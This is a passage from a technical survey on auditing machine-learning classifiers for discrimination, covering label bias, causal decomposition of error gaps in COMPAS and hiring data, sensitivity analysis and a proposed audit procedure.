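| Doubled discrimination | Random forest | −3.8 | +13.3 |
| More Spanish speakers among the young | Random forest | −8 | +14.5 |
| More Spanish speakers among the young | Neural network | −11 | +27 |

In every row, the classifier seems to favour older applicants on the original labels and younger ones on the repaired labels. The neural network trained on the data as collected had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels. Without equalized training data, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 3.8 points even on the original labels. The usual remedy therefore appeared to overcorrect slightly on the original labels, but the repaired labels showed that it had left the bias in place.

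Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about 1 point. When discrimination was doubled, this repair reduced the gap from 13.3 to 4.9 points.

### How far the repair can be trusted

The repair assumes that both age groups should have the same callback rate. That is reasonable here because age was assigned at random, provided that the résumés were comparable. Making them comparable is hard, since a 65-year-old normally has more experience than a 30-year-old. Neumark and colleagues warn that giving both applicants the same experience can distort the result, as can unrecorded differences in skill, and they designed their experiment to address both problems.

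But equal rates don't show whose labels were wrong. If age never helped an older applicant, about a quarter of the younger applicants' callbacks depended on their age, because their rate would otherwise have been 14%, not 19%. The forest can identify kinds of applicants for whom this was more likely, but not which individuals it happened to. The researchers also chose to keep the total number of callbacks fixed, which puts the fair rate at about 16% for everyone. Someone who thinks employers should have treated older applicants as well as younger ones would instead raise the older group's rate to 19%.

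The reported changes in the gap are larger than the repair, as described, can produce. In the data, 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones got callbacks, so changing about 408 labels in each group equalizes the callback rates. That can raise the younger group's false positive rate by at most 408/(10,896 + 408), or 3.6 points, and lower the older group's by at most 408/(21,945 − 408), or 1.9 points. The gap can therefore change by at most 5.5 points, but the random forest's two figures differ by 7.3. With doubled discrimination, the limit is about 11 points and the reported change is 17. Something else must differ between the runs, such as the trained classifier or the test records.

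A reversal is still possible within these limits, but only if the classifier selected roughly 70% of the applicants whose labels changed, compared with 16% of applicants overall. Whether it did depends on which older applicants the repair relabels. Sariola and colleagues say they want those who would have had a callback if they had been younger, which means people with a large age effect. But their printed algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest effect, including any who the forest predicts will do better because they are older. A classifier trained on similar data will tend to select these people, and relabelling them lowers the older group's false positive rate. If the code follows the printed algorithm, part of the reversal may come from this choice.

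The individual age effects are also uncertain because another input reveals an applicant's age. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Sariola and colleagues list résumé type as an input, with categories such as "young", "middle" and "old". Changing only the age therefore has the same problem as changing race without changing a postcode that closely matches it.

In the Spanish-language test, the assumption of equal rates does not hold. If employers called back 20% of Spanish speakers and 14% of other applicants, whatever their age, younger applicants in that sample would have a callback rate of 19.4% and older ones 14.6%, without any age discrimination. The repair would change labels to remove this difference as if it were bias. The 27-point gap may therefore include a real difference in qualifications.

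*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a test in which one group in the résumé data was deliberately made more qualified. Common methods for equalizing outcomes then created discrimination. An employer that applied these methods to its own hiring records would face the same risk, because nothing ensures that the groups in ordinary records are equally qualified.

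The classifiers were also weak, with AUCs of 0.576 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network when trained on unmodified data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a screening tool may seem unbiased only because it is bad at judging applicants. A stronger classifier might copy more of the employers' age bias, or it might instead rely more on real qualifications.

Biased labels can still hide discrimination, but the study doesn't show which subgroups discrimination affected most. Sariola and colleagues compared two age groups and did not rank kinds of applicants by effect or by error. The effect did vary by sex. For sales jobs, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that callback rates were 36% lower for older women than for younger women, and 30% lower for older men than for younger men. The same records could be used to compare rankings by effect and by error directly,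 which earlier studies did not do, with the advantage that the sensitive attribute is random.

### Where employers discriminated most

Zhang and colleagues looked for kinds of applicants with unusually large effects, using 4,870 fictitious résumés from an experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. The experimenters had assigned names to the résumés at random. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

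To estimate which applicants deserved a callback, Zhang and colleagues assumed that bias only ran one way. Employers might reject deserving Black applicants or call back undeserving White ones, but never the reverse. If a share τ of applicants deserve a callback, then

callback rate for Black-sounding names = τ × (1 − α)

rejection rate for White-sounding names = (1 − τ) × (1 − β),

where α is the share of deserving Black applicants whom employers reject and β is the share of undeserving White applicants whom they call back.

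They also assumed that a better résumé changes the share of applicants who deserve a callback but not α or β. Comparing good and weak résumés then cancels out the bias. Suppose that good résumés get callbacks 30% of the time with Black-sounding names and 60% with White-sounding names, while weak résumés get them 20% and 40% of the time. Under these assumptions, the rates are possible only if 60% of applicants with good résumés and 40% of those with weak ones deserve a callback. Employers must then be rejecting half of the deserving Black applicants and calling back no undeserving White applicants.

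In the real data, the method estimated that 1.6% of all decisions were unfair. That is half of the 3.2-point racial gap, as expected if bias affected only applicants with Black-sounding names, who were half of all applicants. The estimated α was close to zero for most kinds of applicants, but about 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all of whom applied for jobs as sales representatives. At the average callback rate, that cluster would have had only 8 to 16 callbacks, so the 60% estimate may depend heavily on the statistical model.

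An ordinary classifier would have continued much of the bias. When Zhang and colleagues had one assign as many callbacks as their own method did, it rejected 65% of the applicants with Black-sounding names whom their method selected. A classifier without access to race rejected 34% of them. Zhang and colleagues did not report errors by occupation, so it is unclear whether a search for high-error subgroups would have found the sales representatives.

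### Predicting cost instead of need

Labels can also be biased when they are recorded correctly but measure the wrong thing. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial tool that produces such scores. The tool's developers wanted to identify the patients who needed the most care, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input.

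The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital to their later costs and medical records. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
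| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool was well calibrated for both groups when judged by cost. Matching patients by score, as in weighted evaluation, would have revealed little with cost as the outcome. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, problems with transport or childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. They did not estimate how much each contributed, so the spending difference does not measure the direct effect of race. A more accurate prediction of cost would reproduce the difference, whatever its source.

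Diagnoses also depend on access to care, so counting chronic conditions could understate how ill Black patients are. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

To estimate how many Black patients the programme missed, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase does not forecast what a better tool would do, because the simulation used each patient's actual health, which a tool has to predict, and never admitted sick White patients from below the cut-off.

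### Changing what the tool predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, each to predict a different outcome. They compared the 3% of patients whom each model rated at highest risk.

| Outcome that the model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
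| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. An auditor who judged all three models by how well they predicted total cost would have preferred the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

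Doctors, who could also refer patients with lower scores, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index of predicted cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a test, and they were still working on a version for use when the study appeared.

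Others have since turned the case into a standard check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tested on models of hospital readmission, covers whether the outcome that a model predicts is a suitable stand-in for patients' health or needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same care programmes to study which inputs a model should use when its label is biased. Extra inputs can then do harm. For example, distance from a clinic may help predict spending because people who live far away get less treatment, but using it would lower their scores even when they are just as ill as patients who live nearby.

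Comparing possible labels doesn't always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on a health-care cost dataset. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, was enough for the tool to identify which of three outcomes (total cost, avoidable cost or active chronic conditions) would produce the least racial bias. The tool can only compare recorded outcomes, so it would not help if all of them were distorted in the same way.

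## How far estimates of the attribute's effect can be trusted

Biased labels distort error counts, which is one reason to estimate the attribute's effect as well. But those estimates depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully test with the data, and different assumptions about the same records lead to different estimates. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that predicts the risk of reoffending.

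### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared defendants' scores with their records over the next two years. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, quote the error rates it found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

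Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score had equal predictive value across races. Among defendants rated high-risk, the share who reoffended was about the same for each race.

Both sides can be right if the groups have different base rates. The four counts of correct and wrong answers imply that

b/(1 − b) = FPR/(1 − FNR) × P/(1 − P),

where b is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and P is precision, the measure behind Northpointe's reply. If P were 60% for both races, ProPublica's rates would require base rates of about 48% for Black defendants and 40% for White defendants. Neither side's figures show why the base rates or the error rates differ.

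### Splitting the error gap

Zhang and Bareinboim derived a formula in 2018 that divides an error gap by cause. It applies the earlier split of total variation to people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who did not reoffend. With S=0 for White and S=1 for Black,

Error gap = Direct(0→1) − Indirect(1→0) − Spurious(1→0).

The formula is easiest to follow as a chain of four rates. These figures are invented.

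| Defendants who did not reoffend | High-risk rating |
|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 20% |
| The same people with only the entry for race changed to Black | 25% |
| The same people if they had been Black, with the prior convictions they would then have had | 35% |
| Black defendants as they are | 45% |

Changing the entry for race raises the rate by 5 points, which is the direct effect. Adding any convictions that the same people would have had as Black people, for instance because police would have stopped them more often, raises the rate from 25% to 35%. The rate for Black defendants is 45%, and the remaining difference comes from other characteristics, such as age. The formula measures the last two differences backwards, as 25% − 35% = −10 points and 35% − 45% = −10 points, and subtracts them, so the gap is 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 points.

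An auditor can calculate the first and last rates from the records and the second by running the classifier on edited inputs. Nobody can observe the third, which depends on how many prior convictions the White defendants would have had if they had been Black. An auditor could estimate that number from Black non-reoffenders of the same age, but prior convictions also affect who reoffends. If they make reoffending more likely, Black defendants who did not reoffend have fewer convictions than other Black defendants, and the estimate would be too low.

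For this reason, Zhang and Bareinboim's estimation theorem does not cover classifiers that use prior convictions. To estimate the direct effect in the Broward County, Florida, records that ProPublica had published, they trained some classifiers without that input. These are their results for false positives, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Uses prior convictions | Accuracy | Error gap | Direct effect |
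|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 74.6% | −7.7 | Not estimated |
| Error gap limited to 1 point | Yes | 73.7% | −0.5 | Not estimated |
| Ordinary | No | Not stated | Not stated | −6.6 |
| Error gap limited to 1 point | No | Not stated | Not stated | +1.5 |
| Direct effect limited to 1 point | No | 72.1% | Not stated | −0.1 |

Under the paper's definition, the minus signs mean fewer false positives for Black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica found. Zhang and Bareinboim don't explain the signs. They also used their own classifiers, so the results don't show how COMPAS itself treats race.

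The direct effect did not need to be left blank in the first two rows. It is the second rate in the chain minus the first, and anyone who can run the classifier can calculate both. Only separating indirect from spurious effects requires the unobservable third rate.

In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim cut a classifier's error gap from 48 to 24 points without losing accuracy, but the sensitive attribute's direct effect grew from 38 to 62 points. The direct effect ran in the opposite direction to the gap, so increasing it helped cancel the other two effects that make up the gap. An auditor who checked only the error gap would have seen an improvement.

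### Bounds instead of a single value

When the data can't determine an effect, researchers can still work out its possible values, an approach called partial identification. In the invented example, 20 points of the gap are indirect or spurious. If the third rate could be anything from 25% to 45%, the indirect part would be between 0 and 20 points. An auditor willing to assume the rate is at most 35% could narrow this to between 0 and 10 points.

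Rho and colleagues automate the search for possible values:

1. A program called Fast Causal Inference checks which variables remain associated when others are held fixed, and finds the causal diagrams that fit. The researchers discard any that contradict common knowledge, such as one in which prior convictions affect race.
2. A variable with a limited number of values stands for the unrecorded causes. For four yes-or-no variables, the researchers prove that 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.
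3. A sampling program draws thousands of complete causal models that fit both the diagram and the records.
4. The researchers calculate the effect in each model and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true effects. However, they leave out the most extreme 5% of models and depend on how the program samples models, so they are not worst-case limits.

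For COMPAS, Rho and colleagues studied the chance of a score above 5 on the 10-point scale. They compared Black defendants with all others, and defendants over 30 with younger ones. The table shows how many percentage points each effect contributes to the raw gap.

| Attribute | Raw gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |

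The ranges for age are too wide to be very useful, and the paper's figures don't all agree. The range for the spurious effect is 58 points wide in the results table but 42 points wide in the text. The table suggests that being older directly lowers the score, but the direct effect averaged over all defendants is between −0.4 and +9.8 points, a mostly positive range.

The range for race is narrow for a different reason. Rho and colleagues' diagram has no arrow from race to the charge, prior convictions or the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the raw gap. The range for the spurious effect is about as wide as ordinary sampling error for several thousand defendants. Their conclusion that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race also follows from the diagram and isn't a separate finding.

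Some or all of the 25 points could be an indirect effect if the diagram had an arrow from race to prior convictions. Zhang and Bareinboim's 2018 diagram for COMPAS has this arrow, and so does the example Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method, in which a judge may be stricter because of racial bias.

Rho and colleagues suggest that the spurious effect may explain the error gap that ProPublica found. If their diagram is right, the 2018 formula would assign the whole gap in false positives to the spurious effect. But they did not analyse whether defendants reoffended, so they have not measured how much of the error gap the spurious effect explains. They also argue that this effect, though called spurious, should count as unfair, because a scoring program could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants.

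### Choosing the diagram

Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery program, or another definition of the variables, could produce a different diagram. Even a diagram with the right arrows may not be enough, because the models researchers usually fit treat the unrecorded causes of different variables as independent. In their 2022 paper on selection, Fawkes and colleagues showed that such models often can't correctly estimate what would have happened to someone had their race or sex been different.

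When several diagrams are plausible, Kusner and colleagues suggest training a classifier to be approximately fair under all of them. An auditor can similarly calculate the effect under each diagram and report how much it changes. For COMPAS, the auditor would first vary the arrow from race to prior convictions.

### Hidden factors and faulty records

Sensitivity analysis asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. For a hidden factor that people either have or lack, and that changes everyone's chance of the outcome by the same amount, the calculation is short:

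bias = (change in the outcome due to the factor) × (difference between the groups in how common it is).

The second term compares people who are alike in everything on record. The direct effect estimated from the Washington mortgage data was 5.5 points. An unrecorded factor that lowers the chance of acceptance by 30 points would explain all of it if the factor were 18 points more common among non-White applicants than among similar White applicants. Someone who knows the lending business can judge whether such a factor is plausible, and the credit variables missing from those records are obvious candidates.

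*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides a general tool for three other problems: labels that measure the wrong thing, people missing from the data, and decision-makers' policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. The user draws the problem as a causal diagram and sets a limit on how large the problem can be. The tool then finds the highest and lowest values that a fairness measure could take within that limit. It needs only the sensitive attribute, the outcome and the prediction. For unmeasured confounding, the paper refers readers to other research.

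One of their examples is COMPAS, where the records show only the reoffenders whom the authorities caught. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 defendants of each race, and 500 of the Black defendants and 600 of the White defendants have no new offence on record. At ProPublica's rates, 225 of those 500 and 138 of those 600 had high-risk ratings. Now suppose that 50 people in each group with no recorded offence did reoffend.

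| Who the 50 undetected reoffenders are | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | 45% | 23% | 22 points |
| Black defendants with high-risk ratings, White defendants without | 39% | 25% | 14 points |
| Black defendants without high-risk ratings, White defendants with | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

The gap could disappear if about 115 Black people and about 115 White people had reoffended undetected, but only in the extreme case where all of those Black people had high-risk ratings and none of those White people did.

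The answer depends heavily on what the user assumes about the faults. If detection is unrelated to defendants' other characteristics, the recorded reoffenders of each race are a fair sample of all reoffenders of that race, so the recorded false negative rate is correct. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such an assumption can create a false sense of security and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

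They examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three. For a classifier trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, the worst-case violation reached its maximum with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing from the data. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, since it doesn't use the recorded outcome. Measures of predictive value were the most fragile. Undetected crime is therefore a problem for both sides of the COMPAS dispute, but probably a bigger one for Northpointe's defence, which relies on predictive value, than for ProPublica's criticism, which relies on error rates.

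### Too few comparable people

An estimate can also depend on a handful of people. In Makhlouf and colleagues' hypothetical school system, 13% of teachers would lose their jobs if every teacher had a weak class. Nearly all of that figure comes from teachers with weak classes in rich neighbourhoods. The system recommends firing 25% of them, but they make up only a fifth of the teachers in those neighbourhoods. In a district of 100 teachers, half of them in rich neighbourhoods, this group would be ten people, and one more firing among them would raise the estimate from 13% to 18%.

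If there were no such teachers, positivity would fail. A statistical model would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other neighbourhoods. Positivity is more likely to fail in narrow subgroups. A subgroup defined partly by race, like the one a search by feature importance found in the COMPAS data, may contain almost nobody of another race to compare.

### Why the largest estimates are usually too large

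Suppose that being non-White lowers the chance of a loan by 5 percentage points in each of 20 subgroups, and that each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The largest of the 20 estimates will be about 12.5 points on average. An auditor who concludes that the subgroup with the largest estimate is the most affected will have mistaken sampling error for a real difference.

When the true effects do vary, the best guess lies between the estimate and the average:

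best guess = average + v/(v + e²) × (estimate − average),

where v is the variance of the true effects and e is the standard error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points around an average of 5, and the standard error is again 4, an estimate of 15 points suggests a true effect of about 8.6. A simpler remedy is to choose the subgroups in one half of the records and estimate their effects in the other half. This removes the exaggeration due to selection but leaves any confounding in place.

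Averaging individual effect estimates over a group can give a biased result even when nobody has selected the group for its effect. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen in a randomized experiment, where there is no confounding. Machine-learning methods are designed to keep total error small across all the data, and they pull uncertain estimates towards the overall average. The resulting errors may cancel across the whole population but not within each group, and the bias is usually largest in small groups.

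Averaging ratios across subgroups can also misstate the effect on the whole group. If men are hired 20% of the time and women 10% in one half of a group, and both are hired 50% of the time in the other half, the average of the two ratios is 1.5. In the whole group, men are hired 35% of the time and women 30%, a ratio of only 1.17.

Persson and colleagues tested a model used by the travel website Booking.com to predict how a free benefit would change users' chances of making a booking. The experiment had 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. For each country, the researchers calculated

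bias = average effect predicted by the model − effect measured in the experiment.

The bias in the smallest countries ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the countries' actual effects. In the five largest countries, it stayed within one standard deviation of zero. The model also underestimated how much the countries differed.

Subtracting the full estimated bias from each country's predictions made the predictions worse for some small countries, because their bias estimates were noisy. It worked better to subtract only a fraction b²/(b² + σ²) of the estimated bias, where b is that estimate and σ is its standard error. The researchers checked the results on separate data, since a correction will always look good on the data used to choose it.

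Estimates of race's effect can be too small or too large. A small subgroup that is badly affected may look average because the method has pulled its estimate towards those of the other subgroups. A subgroup that an auditor picks for its large estimate will probably look worse than it is. Résumé experiments provide results to check these estimates against, but ordinary loan or court records don't.

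### Whether race can be a cause at all

The problems so far concern how to estimate the effect of race. A more basic objection is that there may be no such effect to estimate, because race cannot change while everything else stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct this objection at causal diagrams. Such diagrams assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change without altering the others. This assumption may fail, for example, in a diagram where being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have the same other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so the relation is constitutive, not causal, just as two hydrogen atoms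 and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race are both partly made up of their social meanings. In the Berkeley admissions example, the direct effect of sex is zero when the applicant's department is held fixed. But they think the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in society, so holding the department fixed removes part of what is being studied. They accept that individuals can be exceptions and that an employer can react to a Catholic who never attends Mass, but argue that such cases don't separate a category from its social meaning in society at large. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, to support debate about which practices are wrong.

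Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that, in law, calling an act discrimination both describes and judges it, so no causal estimate can establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair.

One reply is to study what decision-makers perceive. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, point out that a perception, unlike a person's race, can change. A perception also starts at a particular time. Anything that happened before an employer learned an applicant's race can't result from that perception, so researchers can safely hold it fixed. Kusner and colleagues interpret experiments with randomized names as changing perceived race, not race itself.

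Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a set of separate elements, which could include skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can expose people to one racial cue, as in a résumé experiment, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element that can change. The face experiment that varied skin tone separately from hair length fits this approach.

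Both replies narrow the question, and neither gives the effect of race as a whole. A cue can also change more than one perception. Language models, for example, took Hispanic names as a sign that someone was born abroad. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that the associations a cue brings with it are part of what it means to perceive race, not just a flaw in the experiment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the related worry that there may be no firm boundary between what makes up race and what race causes.

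Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that both sides share, namely that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Leavitt defines the effect on a decision-maker as

y(1, v) − y(0, v′),

where y is the decision, 1 and 0 are the racial categories, and v and v′ are the other characteristics of the two people. If v and v′ are the same, this is the all-else-equal effect. If each follows the pattern typical of its racial group, it is the within-race effect. Between the two are mixtures that hold some characteristics fixed and let others vary. All of them compare how the same decision-maker would respond to two different people, so nobody's race has to change.

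The attribute-blind lender's all-else-equal effect is zero because it does not use race, but its within-race effect is the whole 16-point gap in its approvals because age and job vary with race.

Choosing between the all-else-equal effect of race and the within-race effect can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect was positive. Both came from the same randomized data, so we can't tell from statistics alone which one is the effect of race. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes often don't hold for race.

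The dispute matters least for the effect on the prediction, because changing the entry for race in a classifier's input has a definite result, whatever race is. People can still disagree about whether that result measures discrimination. The dispute matters more for the effect on the outcome. An auditor who compares people whose records differ only in race has already chosen the all-else-equal effect. Someone who considers job opportunities part of what race means would let them vary too, and might find a different subgroup most affected even if the classifier's errors were the same.

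## How an audit can combine error analysis with causal measures

An auditor has to decide what counts as harm before calculating anything. The order of the later steps also matters, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a label, subgroup or causal diagram that makes the results look better or worse. The loan records can illustrate each step.

1. Name the decision and the harm. The harm could be refusing someone who would have repaid, which is a false negative, or refusing anyone because of race, which is an effect on the prediction. Pfohl and colleagues stress that fairness depends on how decisions based on a model affect people, not on the model alone. An auditor who skips this step may count a loan to someone who defaults as the same kind of harm as an unjust refusal.

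2. Check what the label measures. The auditor writes down what the classifier should predict and what the records contain, and compares the label with a second measure if there is one. Otherwise, a classifier that copies past discrimination will look accurate. Decisions that someone later reviewed can also help. Sariola plans to compare bail amounts that judges changed after a request for review with amounts they left alone, although defendants who request a review may differ from those who don't. Repairing the labels is possible only with an assumption about what fair outcomes would look like.

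3. Choose the subgroups in one part of the records and test them in another. Otherwise, the auditor may report a subgroup that looks worst only by chance. The list should also include subgroups from a search for differences in outcome, because an error search alone can miss large effects.

4. Report the error level and the error gap, with intervals and base rates. In every subgroup of the loan records, the classifier does little or no better than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. Without the base rates, an auditor might blame the classifier for a difference that comes from how predictable the applicants are.

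5. Compare the groups again after matching their characteristics. Weighted evaluation shows how much of a gap comes from a different mix of people, which an auditor might otherwise take for unequal treatment. Training a separate model for each group then helps to show whether the original one fitted badly. In Pfohl and colleagues' census data, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs left income scores miscalibrated for people in the "Other" category, while separate models reduced the problem.

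6. Estimate the attribute's effects on the outcome and on the prediction separately. An auditor who has only the effect on the outcome may blame a classifier for an employer's discrimination. One who has only the direct effect on the prediction may clear an attribute-blind classifier that reproduces it.

7. Show how hidden factors would change the conclusion. In the loan records, differences in job status account for 6 points of the repayment gap. A hidden factor with a third of that influence would explain the whole 2-point direct effect of race. Stating this keeps readers from treating the estimate as certain, and also from dismissing it merely because some hidden factor might exist.

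### Significant effects where errors are low

An auditor who uses intervals as a pass-or-fail test can reach the wrong conclusion. In the loan records, the direct effect of race on repayment is −2 points in every subgroup, but the estimates are more precise in some subgroups than in others.

| Subgroup | Error level | Direct effect with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or over, steady job | 10% | −2 ± 1.5 points |
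| Under 40, steady job | 20% | −2 ± 1.9 points |
| 40 or over, no steady job | 40% | −2 ± 3.7 points |
| Under 40, no steady job | 49% | −2 ± 4.0 points |
| All | 24% | −2 ± 1.1 points |

An auditor who reported only statistically significant effects would name the two subgroups with the lowest error levels. The other two are smaller, and their outcomes vary more by chance because they are closer to 50–50. The auditor should therefore report every estimate with its interval, and test whether the effects differ from each other before calling any subgroup the most affected.

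### A grid of errors and effects

Once the auditor has both measures, each subgroup falls into one of four cells, depending on whether its error level is high or low and whether the effect on the outcome is large or small. Here, an error level above 25% counts as high, and an effect above 10 percentage points counts as large. In the four hiring subgroups used earlier, for example, the firm hired 50% of both sexes in A, 5% of women and 95% of men in B, 45% of women and 65% of men in C, and 5% of women and 7% of men in D.

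| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| High error | Outcomes may be near 50–50, or missing inputs may inflate both measures. Next, compare subgroups with similar base rates and look for the missing inputs. Attribute-aware: C. Attribute-blind: B and C. | The outcomes may be hard to predict, or the data may be noisy or scarce. Next, improve the data or the model, and check which group bears the more harmful kind of mistake. Attribute-aware: A. Attribute-blind: A. |
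| Low error | The classifier may be copying a biased record through the attribute or a proxy. Next, check the label, compare recorded outcomes between the groups, and change the attribute in the input. Attribute-aware: B. Attribute-blind: none. | The outcomes may be predictable and nearly equal, or the label may hide a disadvantage. Next, check the label and any indirect effects, then give the subgroup low priority. Attribute-aware: D. Attribute-blind: D. |

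When the classifier uses sex as an input, a search for high-error subgroups misses subgroup B because the error level there is only 5%. If the developer removes sex from the inputs, the same search finds B, even though the firm's treatment of its applicants hasn't changed.

An attribute-blind classifier's error level won't always reveal a large effect, even though the cell for this classifier is empty. If a firm hired 5% of women and 25% of men in a subgroup with equal numbers of each, the best attribute-blind classifier would reject everyone and have an error level of 15%, despite the 20-point effect. Under the earlier limit, the effect in such a subgroup could reach 50 points before the error level had to exceed 25%.

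The cut-offs of 25% and 10 points are arbitrary, so auditors should publish the numbers as well as the cells. They should also state which effect they used, because a subgroup with a small direct effect may have a large indirect one.

### Who decides which causal paths are acceptable

Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts doesn't show which parts are wrongful. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity if, for example, it relates to the demands of the job.

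Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn these doctrines into a test. Someone first decides which paths from the attribute to the prediction business necessity covers. The auditor then checks each path:

- If business necessity doesn't cover the path, the effect on the prediction must be zero.
- If it does, the effect on the prediction must equal the effect on the outcome along the same path. The classifier may pass on the existing difference, but may not enlarge or shrink it.

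Accepting no causal path from the sensitive attribute leads to demographic parity, while accepting every path leads to predictive parity, which is calibration between the groups. A classifier can't satisfy both criteria unless the attribute and the outcome are unrelated. Intermediate standards accept some paths and reject others.

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the test to COMPAS. They imagine a court that allows predictions to differ between racial groups because of age and sex, but not because of race itself, earlier offences or the current charge. The table shows differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean higher rates for non-White defendants. The last column shows results for a classifier they adjusted to meet the court's standard.

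| Path | Acceptable to the court | Effect on reoffending | Effect on COMPAS prediction | Effect on adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Indirect | No | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious | Yes | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails on the direct and indirect paths. It would probably fail on the indirect path even if the court accepted earlier offences and charges as relevant, because that effect is 2.7 points larger for the prediction than for reoffending. The 6-point direct effect is also evidence against the diagram that Rho and colleagues used, which has no arrow from race to the score, unless a hidden factor explains it.

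Plečko and Bareinboim describe their choice of acceptable paths as arbitrary and say that law and social consensus usually settle it. When they accepted more paths, the classifier became more accurate and came closer to predictive parity, but the racial gap in its predictions widened. An auditor can report such results for each choice a court might make, but has no special authority to make the choice.

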